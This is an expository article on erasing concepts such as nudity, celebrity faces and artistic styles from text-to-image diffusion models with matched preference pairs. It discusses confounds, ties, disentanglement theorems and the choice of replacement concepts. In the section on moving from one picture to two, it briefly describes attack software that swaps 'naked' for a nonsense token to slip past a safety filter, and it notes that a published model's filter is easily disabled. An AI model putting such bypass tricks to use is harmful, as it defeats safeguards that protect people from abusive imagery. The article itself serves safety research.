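# Can minimal counterfactual pairs isolate a single concept for removal from a generative model?

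## Background: removing a concept with paired examples

Concept erasure means changing a trained generative model so that it stops producing one kind of content but still produces everything else. The content to be removed, called the *target concept*, may be nudity, a painter's style or a particular actor's face. Most of the research concerns text-to-image models, which turn a written request (the prompt) into a picture. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes the aim as a model that does not produce the target concept even when a user explicitly asks for it.

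One family of methods trains the model on pairs of pictures that ideally differ only in that one contains the target concept. Two such pictures form a *matched pair*, or minimal counterfactual pair, and the picture without the target is the *counterpart*. Training teaches the model to prefer the counterpart, in the hope of removing only what differs between the two pictures.

### What a diffusion model does

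Researchers run most erasure experiments on Stable Diffusion, an open diffusion model. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes how training adds small amounts of random noise to clean images over many steps until only noise remains. The model learns to reverse this process by predicting the noise in a noisy image.

In symbols, a clean image $x_0$ and a sample of noise $\epsilon$ combine into a noisy image

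$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, so that later steps hold less image and more noise. The model, with weights $\theta$, outputs a guess $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$, where $c$ stands for the prompt. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2$. Some newer models predict a "velocity" towards the clean image instead of the noise, as *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025) explains, but the principle is the same.

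To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, takes some of it away and repeats, usually for 50 steps or more. The prompt steers each step. A text encoder turns the words into numbers, and these enter the denoising network through layers called cross-attention. The network makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampling procedure exaggerates the difference between them:

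$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + w\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\bigr), \qquad w > 1$$

Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

The prompt only steers the model, and the ability to draw a tree or a body lies in weights used for every picture. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car. Cross-attention layers contribute to the car when the prompt contains the word, while other layers help to draw it whether the word is there or not. Nobody can erase "car" by finding its weights and deleting them, because the model uses the same weights for other things. Because of this sharing, which researchers call *entanglement*, changing one concept changes others that use the same internal features.

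### Why remove a concept after training

Some of the reasons for removing a concept are legal. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has prohibited AI-generated non-consensual sexual and intimate content and child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may not place an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, add copyright, trademark and the right to erasure of personal data under European privacy law.

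None of this requires erasure. The safeguards that Kitson mentions, safe prompt design and abuse detection, can work outside the model as long as the provider runs it. Once a developer publishes the weights, users run the model themselves. The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, and Gandikota and colleagues note that anyone could easily disable it. A developer who wants a published model to lack a concept therefore has to change the weights.

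The obvious way to remove a concept from a generative model is to filter it out of the training data and train again. Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, tried this with version 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. On a benchmark of 4,703 risky prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and still found 417 from the filtered version 2.0. Training remains expensive. *Z-Image* (Z-Image Team, Alibaba Group, 2025) presents a model designed to be economical, and training it still used 314,000 GPU-hours, or about $628,000.

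Unsafe images that the filter missed seem to explain only part of the leftover nudity. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model on several versions of a dataset that differed in the share of unsafe images. When they removed every flagged image, 16.6% of the outputs were still unsafe. A much stricter filter, which discarded any image flagged by at least one of four classifiers, only reduced this to 13.6%. These are not rates for ordinary use, because nine in ten of the test prompts were adversarial (written to draw out unsafe pictures) and "unsafe" covered nine categories, from hate to disasters. On harmless prompts, the rate was about 1%. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the model combines what it knows, so a model that can draw people and skin can produce some things that its training images lacked.

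Editing a finished model takes little compute by comparison. In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) do it in about 15 minutes on a single graphics card.

### From one picture to two

Many early erasure methods worked through the prompt, training the model to react to "nudity" as if the user had typed something harmless. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, object that this does not cover "naked", "erotic" and many indirect expressions. It also does not cover nonsense words. Attack software can replace "naked" in "A naked man riding a bike" with "grponypui", and the new prompt gets past a safety filter. Park and colleagues therefore trained on images because they wanted to remove the visual concept itself, whatever the wording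 of the prompt.

Suppose we want to remove nudity from a model, and our example image shows a naked woman in a forest. A crude method is to run ordinary training backwards, adjusting the weights to increase the error on this image. But the error is a single number that combines mistakes about the trees with mistakes about the skin, so it doesn't identify the skin as the thing to remove. Park and colleagues warn that the model would lose women and forests along with nudity. Adding pictures of nudes on beaches and in bedrooms would help a little, because the pictures would no longer all contain forests. But they would all still contain people, so the training couldn't separate nudity from people.

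To address this, Park and colleagues pair the first picture with a second one of the same woman, now clothed, in the same forest. They make the second picture by adding some noise to the first and having the model remove it while being guided away from nudity. The pair shows what to remove (the nudity) and what to keep (the woman and the forest). They write that because each pair differs only in the unsafe concept, "the unrelated concepts remain unaffected."

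They call the method Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO) and present it as the first use of preference optimisation for unlearning. *Preference optimisation* trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred example relative to a dispreferred one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model, the *reference model*. DUO builds on a common variant, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns directly from the pairs, without a separate model to score the outputs. For the forest pair, training pulls the model towards the clothed picture and pushes it away from the naked one. Where the pictures agree, the pull and the push should roughly cancel, so the remaining effect is to move the model from bare skin towards clothing.

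DPO came to image models from language models, and matched pairs also work with text. To remove a piece of knowledge, Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, have a language model write a false but coherent answer to a question, with reasoning that leads to it, and then train the model to prefer this text to what it would otherwise have written. The target can also be a habit. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes pairs in which a user states a wrong answer to a trivia question and the preferred reply disagrees, and *TD-DPO* (2026) applies preference training to flattery in clinical conversations about autism.

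DUO dates from 2024, and Park and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is now an old model. It is still a useful starting point because they make the case for matched pairs clearly and later researchers have tested the method. Patel and colleagues, for example, build their pairs in the same way and include DUO among the methods they compare.

The argument for minimal pairs assumes that the pictures in a pair differ only in the target, and that a model trained on such pairs changes only in the target. Park and colleagues' paper gives some reason to doubt both assumptions. They say that their editing procedure yields pictures with "similar coarse features", which is a much weaker claim than that the pictures match in everything but nudity. They also found in early experiments that DPO alone did not preserve the model's other abilities well enough, so they added a *retention term*,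 an extra part of the loss that keeps the model close to its old behaviour. They concede in their conclusion that unrelated concepts may be harmed if they look too much like the target. The unqualified claim that unrelated concepts stay unaffected is therefore best read as a hypothesis.

### Three tests, and two ways to fail

To isolate a concept, a method has to pass three tests, which correspond closely to requirements that George and colleagues set out for any erasure method:

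- **The target is gone.** The model no longer draws naked people, however the user phrases the request.
- **Neighbouring concepts are kept.** A *neighbouring concept* is one that should stay but shares features with the target. For nudity, that might be swimwear or a bare-shouldered portrait. When the target is one actor's face, it is other faces.
- **Everything else is unchanged.** Given the same prompt and the same starting noise, the edited model draws practically the same tractor as the original.

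Neighbouring concepts need their own test because a general one will usually miss damage to them. Researchers often check an edited model on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, but *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that most of what those captions describe has little to do with the removed concept. A model could still draw COCO's buses and pizzas perfectly after losing the ability to draw swimwear. *SELECT* (2025) finds that side effects concentrate among the concepts closest in meaning to the target, so those are the ones to test. In their experiments on celebrities, Patel and colleagues report separate scores for how often a detector still recognises the target's face, how often it recognises other celebrities, and how much pictures change for prompts that don't name anyone.

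The word "unchanged" is awkward because it can be judged against two standards. For George and colleagues, the ideal is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Hardly anyone can afford to train one for comparison, so experimenters mostly compare with the original model instead. The two standards may give different results. Users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 complained that filtering had made its pictures worse, and if they were right, a model that kept all of the original's skill would make better pictures than the ideal model. However, Friedrich and colleagues measured no loss of quality from filtering in their own models. The ideal model might not even pass the first test, since they still got a lot of unsafe output after filtering.

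A method that fails the first test has removed too little, which can be hard to detect. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model that can no longer generate a concept from one that only avoids it. Both produce a harmless picture from an ordinary prompt, but only the second will still generate the concept when an attacker finds the right input.

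A method that fails either of the other tests has removed too much. In an example from *GrOCE* (2025), attempts to erase Van Gogh's style tend to damage the concepts of impressionism and brushstrokes too, because the concepts overlap inside the model. On this view, perfectly clean removal is infeasible in practice, and better pictures alone would not change that. Lu and colleagues also found that the methods that removed a concept most thoroughly often did more harm to unrelated ones.

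A flawed set of pairs can cause both at once. If the clothed pictures are all slightly brighter than the naked ones, brightness is a *confound*, something besides the target that differs systematically between the two sides, and the model may learn to brighten its pictures in general. If the naked pictures also show only women, the model may go on drawing naked men. Many concepts have several such *facets*, separate features through which they appear. Park and colleagues found violence hard to remove as a single concept, so they trained separately against blood, suffering, guns and horror.

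## What matched pairs can and cannot tell a model

A careful editor can keep the brightness the same in both pictures of a pair, but bare skin is harder to hold constant. Dressing the naked woman in the forest covers her skin, so the pictures differ in both nudity and bare skin, however good the editing is. From this pair, a model can learn only that some difference between the pictures makes the clothed one better. That difference could be nudity, bare skin or the absence of fabric. The pair also doesn't show whether the same preference applies to men, marble statues or a family on a beach, since it contains none of them. This is *underdetermination*, where several rules fit the same evidence but give different results for new cases.

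Researchers met this problem in robotics before anyone used pairs to erase concepts. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores behaviour, on 52,326 preferences between simulated robot runs. In one task, the robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. Nearly all the runs approached the mouth from the front, so the rules "the spoon is close to the mouth" and "the spoon is further back towards the head" ranked them almost identically. The reward model learned the second rule. It still predicted 97.6% of held-out preferences correctly, because those runs came from the front too. A robot trained to maximise this reward pushed the spoon towards the head and even behind it, and succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

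Those pairs compared whole runs, which differed in many ways, so minimal pairs should do better. Minimal pairs rule out some possible explanations, but they can't narrow them to one if two features always change together.

### Nudity and bare skin in numbers

A toy example makes this exact. Describe each image by two numbers: $n$, which is 1 if the image shows nudity and 0 if it doesn't, and $s$, the amount of bare skin on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that training gives each image a penalty

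$$p = w_n\,n + w_s\,s$$

and that the model avoids images with a high penalty. In every training pair, the naked picture exceeds the clothed one by 1 in nudity and by 0.8 in skin, a difference of $(1,\ 0.8)$. We want the penalties of the two pictures to differ by 1, so the weights must satisfy

$$w_n + 0.8\,w_s = 1$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. The weights $(1,\ 0)$ solve it and penalise only nudity, which is what we want. The weights $(0,\ 1.25)$ also solve it, but they penalise only skin.

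Ordinary gradient training reaches a solution in between. Each step moves the weights in proportion to the difference between the two pictures, so if both weights start at zero, they grow in the ratio 1 to 0.8 until the gap reaches 1. They end at $(0.61,\ 0.49)$, which is also the smallest change to the weights that solves the equation. A beach photo with no nudity and a fair amount of skin ($n = 0$, $s = 0.6$) then gets a penalty of $0.49 \times 0.6 = 0.29$, almost a third of the gap between a naked picture and its clothed counterpart, so the model learns to avoid a harmless picture. A naked figure half hidden by a door, with $s = 0.2$, gets a penalty of only 0.71, where the right weights would give it 1, so the model avoids it too weakly.

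A thousand more pairs with the same difference would change nothing, because each would repeat the same equation. Varying the amount of skin helps a little. If some of the counterparts wear less, so that their pairs differ by $(1,\ 0.4)$, the smallest weights that give every pair a gap of at least 1 are $(0.86,\ 0.34)$, and the penalty on the beach photo falls to 0.21. It doesn't reach zero, because a preference label records only which picture is better. If the labels also specified that both gaps were exactly 1, the two kinds of pair would determine the weights.

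A pair that differs only in how much skin is visible, marked as equally good, determines both weights. For example, two clothed pictures of the same woman, one in long sleeves and one in a sleeveless top, might have a difference of $(0,\ 0.5)$. Equal penalties require $0.5\,w_s = 0$, so $w_s = 0$, and the first equation then gives $w_n = 1$. The penalty on the beach photo is then zero. To stop the model from learning the confound, we need examples in which the confound varies while the label stays the same.

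### Ties in preference training

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study almost this set-up for DPO in *Selective Tie Learning*. They call a pair of equally good responses a *tie*. Their theory covers log-linear models like the one in the toy example, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines each response's probability. They divide the features into core ones, which determine the preference, and spurious ones, which only correlate with it.

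DPO learns to rely on a spurious feature in two ways. The feature may differ on average between preferred and dispreferred responses, so that it predicts the winner directly. Or it may correlate with a core feature and gain some of that feature's predictive power, which Moya and colleagues call leakage. Pairs made by dressing naked people have both problems. Because these problems come from how the pairs are sampled, the reliance persists even with unlimited data from the same source.

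In their method, each of the two tied responses counts as the winner half the time. Averaged over the two cases, one tie pushes against the spurious weights with a force of

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

where $d$ is the difference in spurious features, $m$ is the preference that the model currently shows between the two responses, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how closely DPO holds the model to the reference model. If the model is already indifferent, $m$ is zero and the tie does nothing. Moya and colleagues therefore pick the ties on which the model shows the strongest unwarranted preference. In log-linear models, neural networks and large language models, this selection reduced the reliance about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties.

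Ties have two limitations. When several spurious features are involved, a tie can increase the overall reliance on them, because the other weights readjust in response. Someone also has to know what to vary. Moya and colleagues make their ties by applying a known transformation to the preferred response, one that changes the spurious features and roughly preserves the core ones. If we suspect that skin is a confound, we can easily shorten a sleeve, but we can't design such a change for a confound that nobody has noticed.

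Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, work around this for reward models that score written answers. They have a language model rewrite an answer to be better or worse in one respect, such as factuality, and train on the original and the rewrite as a pair. They acknowledge that these edits also change other things, such as length when an answer is made clearer. So they also train on ties, which they make by putting the same two answers under an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so they label the two as equal, which trains the reward model to ignore every incidental difference between them, including those nobody has identified. Reward models trained on edited pairs plus ties outperformed a model trained on edited pairs alone, for every kind of tie they tried.

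The trick doesn't carry over to erasing nudity, because we don't want the naked picture under any prompt, whereas a factual error stops mattering when the question changes. Labeling the forest pair a tie under the prompt "a tractor" would teach the model that nudity is sometimes fine. For images, somebody has to make the ties by hand or by a further edit, and that edit can go wrong. Srivastava and colleagues note that paraphrasing an answer to change only its style may also change its quality. Similarly, swapping a dress for a bikini might make a picture more sexual, and then the two pictures wouldn't be equally good.

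### Confounds and parts of the concept

Ties can vary sleeve length while nudity stays absent, because clothed people show varying amounts of skin. No tie can do this for exposed genitals, since no clothed picture shows them. Exposed genitals are part of what nudity is (*constitutive* of it), so training against them isn't a mistake.

Political scientists face the same question when they use texts as experimental treatments. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, ask when a researcher can credit an effect to one feature of a text. Suppose that we want to know whether negative campaign advertisements reduce turnout. We can assign advertisements to readers at random, but we can't insert negativity without changing the words, and the new words may change something else. Fong and Grimmer call the feature of interest a *latent treatment*, because a researcher can manipulate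 it only through the text. They show that the plain comparison of averages gives the right answer if at least one of two conditions holds:

- The other features are independent of the feature of interest, so they are equally common in texts with it and without it.
- The other features make no difference to the outcome on average.

Their invented example shows what happens when both fail. The other feature is whether the advertisement discusses policy. Negativity lowers turnout from 40% to 35% when the advertisement doesn't discuss policy, and from 50% to 39% when it does. Half of all the advertisements discuss policy, so the true average effect is a fall of 8 percentage points. But only a quarter of the negative advertisements discuss policy, compared with two thirds of the others. Average turnout is therefore 36% for the negative advertisements and 46.7% for the others, a difference of 10.7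 points. Randomly assigning readers can't correct this, because the imbalance is between the texts.

Editing only one part of a picture is an attempt to meet the independence condition, but the edit that covers skin breaks it. Ties provide evidence for the other condition by showing the model cases in which skin varies and the outcome stays the same. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes how, in ordinary preference data, a user's expertise can affect both which responses they see and which they prefer. Erasure pairs avoid this difficulty because the experimenter fixes the label, so no rater's background affects it.

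Fong and Grimmer treat some features that accompany negativity as part of the treatment rather than as confounds. For example, a negative advertisement usually has a negative tone. They regard the tone as a consequence of the kind of advertisement, so they advise against adjusting for it. If a feature can occur only when the treatment is present, they say the researcher can either measure it and adjust for it or include it in the definition of the treatment. Their framework also requires that every combination of background features occur both with and without the treatment. We can use this requirement as a rough test for images. If a feature appears in acceptable pictures, we can vary it in those pictures and mark the results as ties, but if it never does, we should count it as part of the concept.

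By this test, the same measurement can be a confound at some values but not at others. Moderate amounts of skin are a confound because they also appear in swimwear photographs. The most extreme amounts appear only in nude pictures, so ties can't cover them, and a complex model could learn one response to moderate skin and another to extreme skin. The linear example can't show this because it has a single weight for all amounts of skin.

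Matched pairs also do not determine what counts as part of the concept, so developers must decide that before choosing the pairs. For example, a bare breast in a medical photograph could count as nudity or as something acceptable that shares a feature with nudity. If the model can no longer generate such photographs, a developer who included them in the target will consider that a success, while one who excluded them will consider it damage. The second developer can pair such a photograph with a clothed version and label the two a tie. A habit like flattery requires similar decisions, because endorsing a false claim seems essential to flattery, while a warm tone can occur without flattery.

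Srivastava and colleagues prove that edited pairs let a reward model recover the features that determine quality, even among many irrelevant ones. The proof assumes that the edits are perfect and that the irrelevant features are not effects of the relevant ones. The second assumption fails for nudity, because undressing someone exposes skin.

Fong and Grimmer also show that one pair gives little evidence about other settings. An experiment with a single text per condition holds the rest of that text fixed, so it measures a *local* effect. Negativity might work differently in a longer or more complex advertisement. Extending the result to other texts means assuming that the treatment doesn't interact with such features. Among the 29 survey experiments they reviewed from two leading journals, 97% used a single text per condition. They recommend writing many versions for each condition. The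 forest pair has the same limitation. Even with a perfect edit, it can't show whether the model handles nudity in oil paintings the way it handles nudity in photographs.

### What the theorems guarantee

Disentanglement, a branch of machine learning, studies the more ambitious problem of learning to represent each independent feature of the data separately, just from examples. Its theorems treat an image as the output of a generator $g$ whose inputs are several hidden factors, such as the size, shape and colour of an object. The goal is to learn a generator in which each input controls one factor. This is impossible in general from single images without further assumptions, but pairs can make it possible.

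Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, divide the goal into two properties. Write $z_I$ for the input that should control the factor $I$ (say, size), $z_{\setminus I}$ for all the other inputs, and $e^*$ for a perfect instrument that reads the factors off an image. The input is *consistent* with size if size stays the same whenever $z_I$ does, whatever happens to the other inputs:

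$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|e^*_I\bigl(g(z_I, z_{\setminus I})\bigr) - e^*_I\bigl(g(z_I, z'_{\setminus I})\bigr)\bigr\|^2 = 0$$

It is *restricted* to size if changing $z_I$ alone changes nothing except size:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|e^*_{\setminus I}\bigl(g(z_I, z_{\setminus I})\bigr) - e^*_{\setminus I}\bigl(g(z'_I, z_{\setminus I})\bigr)\bigr\|^2 = 0$$

Neither consistency nor restrictiveness implies the other, and a different kind of pair guarantees each. *Share pairing* uses two images that have the same size and may differ in everything else, and it guarantees consistency. *Change pairing* uses two images that differ only in size, and it guarantees restrictiveness. If a model reproduces the change pairs by altering only $z_I$, and only size differs within those pairs, then $z_I$ can't affect anything but size.

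A minimal counterfactual pair is a change pair. At best, it gives the model an input for nudity that affects nothing else. This is relevant to the tests for neighbouring concepts and for everything else. It doesn't guarantee that nudity depends on this input alone. Some nudity might also come from elsewhere, such as an input for classical painting, and survive the removal. Ruling that out requires share pairs, which are pictures that match on nudity but otherwise have little in common.

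Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on rendered images of simple shapes, training each for only one of the two properties on a single factor, and found that the two properties were strongly correlated. Because the pairs don't guarantee this correlation, they attribute it to the models' built-in tendencies, but they leave the reason as an open question. The result is encouraging, but it may not hold for photographs of people, which are far more complex than coloured shapes in an empty room.

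Edited images don't quite meet the theorem's assumptions. If every edit changes both nudity and skin, the guarantee covers the two as a block and doesn't ensure that the model separates them. Shu and colleagues prove a rule that can split such a block. If one set of pairs changes nudity and skin, and another changes nudity and lighting, training on both guarantees restrictiveness for nudity, the only factor they share. But the second set would need pairs in which nudity changes and skin doesn't, and those hardly exist. Pairs that vary skin alone are easier to find. Training on them guarantees that the input for skin doesn't affect nudity, though the input for nudity may still affect skin. That is tolerable for erasure, because the model can still draw skin without nudity.

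The theory also requires that every factor can be determined exactly from the image, which steam or shadow can prevent. For some of the rules, the data must contain a path between any two combinations of factors, and each step may change only one of the groups of factors that the rule combines. Such a path may not exist if naked and clothed pictures never overlap in the amount of skin they show.

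Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, drop the requirement to know which factors change. The learner knows only how many do. They prove that any model which reproduces the distribution of the pairs must then separate all the factors, up to relabelling and rescaling each one. The assumptions are that:

- the factors are independent of one another and vary continuously;
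- the same number of them changes in every pair;
- the generator is smooth and invertible;
- for each factor, two randomly drawn pairs have some chance of having that factor, and no other, in common among the factors they hold fixed.

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may not hold in practice. Still, they trained over 15,000 models on five datasets, including one of real images of a robot arm, and reliably learned well-separated factors from pairs without annotations.

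Erasure pairs violate the last assumption by design. Every pair changes nudity, so none holds it fixed. The theorem is meant to separate every factor, so it requires different pairs to change different factors. A collection devoted to one concept provides very little of this variation, even if every edit is flawless. Independence also fails, because a naked person necessarily shows more skin.

More recent work allows dependent concepts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, study pairs of texts in which several unknown concepts change at once. One example turns a "pretty pink round matte frame" into an "ugly grey round metallic frame", which changes three concepts but keeps the shape and the object. They take the difference between the model's internal representations of the two texts and look for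 the explanation with the fewest concept changes. Under their assumptions, this recovers each changing concept up to order and scale. The key assumption, diversity, is that for every concept $k$, each of the other changing concepts changes in some pair where $k$ stays fixed. Two concepts that always change together violate this, and Joshi and colleagues note that the method then can't be expected to separate them.

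For nudity and skin, the condition requires some pairs that change only skin and others that change only nudity. The toy example didn't need the second kind because its pictures were labeled by which was better. Joshi and colleagues' method has no labels, so it has to discover the concepts from the differences alone. Preference pairs have an advantage here, since the learner can infer from a tie on skin that it should ignore skin. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from datasets that each result from a different, unknown intervention on several concepts. The number of datasets needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts, but the datasets must differ in what they change, and repeated edits of nudity count as one kind of intervention however many there are.

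### A model whose features are already mixed

The theorems of Shu et al. and Locatello et al. apply to a generator that learns to reproduce the pairs themselves. Erasure starts from an already trained model that has no input reserved for nudity, and preference training only adjusts the probabilities of the two pictures in each pair. The theorems' guarantees would therefore not extend to erasure, even with ideal pairs.

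Joshi and colleagues come closer, because they analyse language models that others trained. They assume that the model represents concepts linearly, as directions that add up, and that the changing concepts stay distinct from one another. On artificial word pairs with correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90 on a measure where 1 means perfect recovery, while other methods without labels scored between 0.50 and 0.58. On more natural text, it scored only 0.71 for sycophancy and 0.62 for refusal. A simple linear classifier with access to the labels scored 1.00 and 0.90 on those two, so the representations contained the information, but the unlabelled pairs didn't fully isolate it.

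A pretrained model also introduces a harmless kind of underdetermination. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, examine steering vectors, which researchers compute from contrasting prompts and add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Using a linear approximation, they prove that many different vectors have the same effect on the output, because changes in some directions have no effect on later layers. Their experiments are less convincing because they count two vectors as equivalent when the outputs differ little, which would also happen if neither vector did much. In any case, it doesn't matter which of two internal changes an eraser makes if the outputs agree on every prompt. Underdetermination is harmful when two changes have the same effect on the training pictures but different effects on pictures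 of the beach.

Mixed features make that harmful case harder to avoid. Suppose the model in the toy example combines nudity and skin in one internal feature, $f = n + s$, and training can adjust only a single weight $u$ on it. The preference pairs require $1.8\,u = 1$, while the tie between long sleeves and a sleeveless top requires $0.5\,u = 0$. No value of $u$ satisfies both, so training must either penalise skin along with nudity or leave nudity unpenalised, even though the pairs now contain all the information needed to separate them. Fine-tuning a real network can also change the layers that compute $f$, so it might build a separate feature for nudity. Without the tie, though, the preference pairs don't require a separate feature, because $u = 0.56$ already satisfies them all, and the beach photo gets a penalty of 0.33.

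## Choosing what replaces the concept

The counterpart to the image of the naked woman in the forest could show her in a winter coat, a summer dress or a bikini. All three show the same scene without nudity, but the coat hides almost all of her skin, so the coat pair would link nudity to bare skin more closely than the bikini pair would. The choice of counterpart therefore partly determines what the model loses.

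Nudity is the easiest case because it has an obvious opposite. Park and colleagues generate their unsafe pictures with the prompt "naked" and edit them with the prompt "dressed", so the model determines which clothes appear.

A face can be replaced with another face, though it has no opposite. To remove a celebrity, Patel and colleagues replace the name in the editing prompt with "a man" or "a woman". The counterpart is whatever face the model generates for those words. If it typically generates a woman younger than the actress being removed, age becomes a confound.

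Van Gogh's style is harder to replace, because every picture has some style. If the counterpart is a photograph, the two images also differ in medium, and the model could lose the ability to generate paintings in general. Using another painter's work avoids this, but then we have to decide whether thick brushstrokes are part of Van Gogh's style or only accompany it.

Replacements are hardest to choose for objects. Suppose we want to remove cats, starting from a picture of a cat on a sofa. The counterpart could be an empty sofa or a dog on the same sofa. With the empty sofa, the two pictures also differ in fur, eyes and the presence of any animal, so the model might stop drawing pets. Using the dog protects the model's ability to draw fur and pets, but trains it to draw dogs when asked for cats.

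### Removing objects without a counterpart

Patel and colleagues call preference objectives "ill-defined" for objects because an object has no single natural counterpart. They drop the preferred picture from the loss and train the model to move away from pictures of the object. They keep the retention term, which uses separately generated pictures of things the model should still draw.

They tested this on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes such as churches, golf balls and garbage trucks. They removed one class at a time, then measured how often a classifier failed to recognise the removed class and how often it still recognised the others. Their score, the harmonic mean of these two rates, averaged 75.66 over the ten classes, compared with 74.42 for FADE, a rival method that doesn't use preference pairs.

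Both scores are close to the maximum of about 76.6, which a method would score if it removed the target completely and left everything else unchanged. The maximum is below 100 because the classifier recognised the other classes in only 62% of the original model's pictures. By this measure, a developer doesn't need a counterpart to remove an object.

The result doesn't show that pairs are unnecessary, because it comes from a comparison with FADE, which doesn't use them either. The classes also have little in common. A method that removed every lorry along with the garbage truck would score no worse, because none of the other nine classes is a lorry. Without a counterpart, nobody has decided what the model should draw when a user asks for a garbage truck.

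### Which replacements do the least damage

Even when an object has no natural counterpart, some choices of counterpart can be better than others. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) compared such choices systematically in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They used prompts instead of pairs of pictures, training the model to respond to "garbage truck" as it used to respond to some other phrase. That phrase serves as the counterpart, so their results are relevant to matched pairs, but only as indirect evidence.

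They first measured how much erasing one concept from a model damages others. Their test set, NetFive, has 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. For each concept, they generated 500 pictures before and after an erasure, counted how often the concept was in a classifier's top five predictions, and took the fall in that count as the damage. To find close neighbours, they looked at which concepts the classifier confused with the target. For example, "Clumber spaniel" was in its top ten predictions for 315 of 500 pictures of English springers.

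The damage was mostly limited to related concepts. Erasing English springers with an empty prompt as the replacement degraded the other dog breeds but had little effect on most of the vehicles and buildings. The exceptions were bell cotes (small bell shelters on church roofs) and oboes, which got worse whatever the researchers erased. The original model already drew these two poorly, so weakly learned concepts seem to be at risk even when they are unrelated to the target. Erasing nudity also did little damage to the 25 concepts, but none of them is closely related to nudity, so we can't infer from this result how it would affect a related concept such as swimwear.

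Bui and colleagues then held the target fixed and varied the replacement:

- A synonym did the least damage but also erased the target least effectively.
- An unrelated concept did about as much damage as an empty prompt.
- A general term, such as "dog" for an English springer, still damaged related concepts and erased some targets slightly less well.
- A close relative, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck, preserved the other concepts best in all five groups.

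Their rule is therefore to choose a replacement closely related to the target but not a synonym. The result for general terms is the least intuitive, since "dog" seems like the most neutral replacement for "springer spaniel".

### Searching for a replacement automatically

Choosing by hand is slow when there are many targets, so Bui and colleagues turn the rule into an optimisation problem. Write $c_e$ for the concept to erase, $c_t$ for a candidate replacement, $\theta$ for the original model and $\theta'$ for the edited one. They solve

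$$\min_{\theta'}\ \max_{c_t}\ \|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_t)\|^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_t)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_t)\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term measures how far the edited model's response to the target is from the original model's response to the replacement. The second measures how much the edit has changed the replacement itself. The procedure runs as follows:

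1. Take the 100 concepts in a vocabulary whose text representations are closest to the target's, and start with an equal mixture of them as the replacement.
2. Adjust the mixture to make the loss larger. The first term favours candidates that look different from the target, which rules out synonyms. The second favours candidates that the edit has already damaged, which are likely to be neighbours because damage is local.
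3. Hold the mixture fixed and adjust the model to make the same loss smaller. The target's prompt now produces something closer to the replacement, and the replacement itself recovers.
4. Repeat, starting each time from the previous mixture.

Bui and colleagues used this to erase five Imagenette classes at once and keep the other five. The classifier listed the right class among its five best guesses for 95.6% of the pictures of the kept classes, compared with 97.6% for the original model and 79.9% for the best competing method. For the erased classes, the right class was missing from the five best guesses in 95.7% of pictures. One competing method reached 100%, but it damaged the kept classes much more.

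The result depends heavily on the vocabulary. When ChatGPT supplied a list of things resembling each target, the kept classes did slightly better, but the erasure rate was only 41.8%, compared with 93.5% for a vocabulary of ImageNet classes in the same test. For "church", the search on ChatGPT's list settled on chapels, altar rooms and shrines, which are too similar to churches. With the ImageNet classes, it began with close relatives and moved to less related concepts. "Closely related but not a synonym" therefore covers a wide range of concepts, and someone still has to decide how similar the replacement can be to the target.

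### Sibling concepts

*SELECT* defines that range more precisely. It calls the replacement an anchor and looks for a *sibling*, which is a concept in the same parent category as the target that can't share the target's defining attributes. For example, a dachshund is a sibling of a corgi because both are dog breeds and no purebred dog is both.

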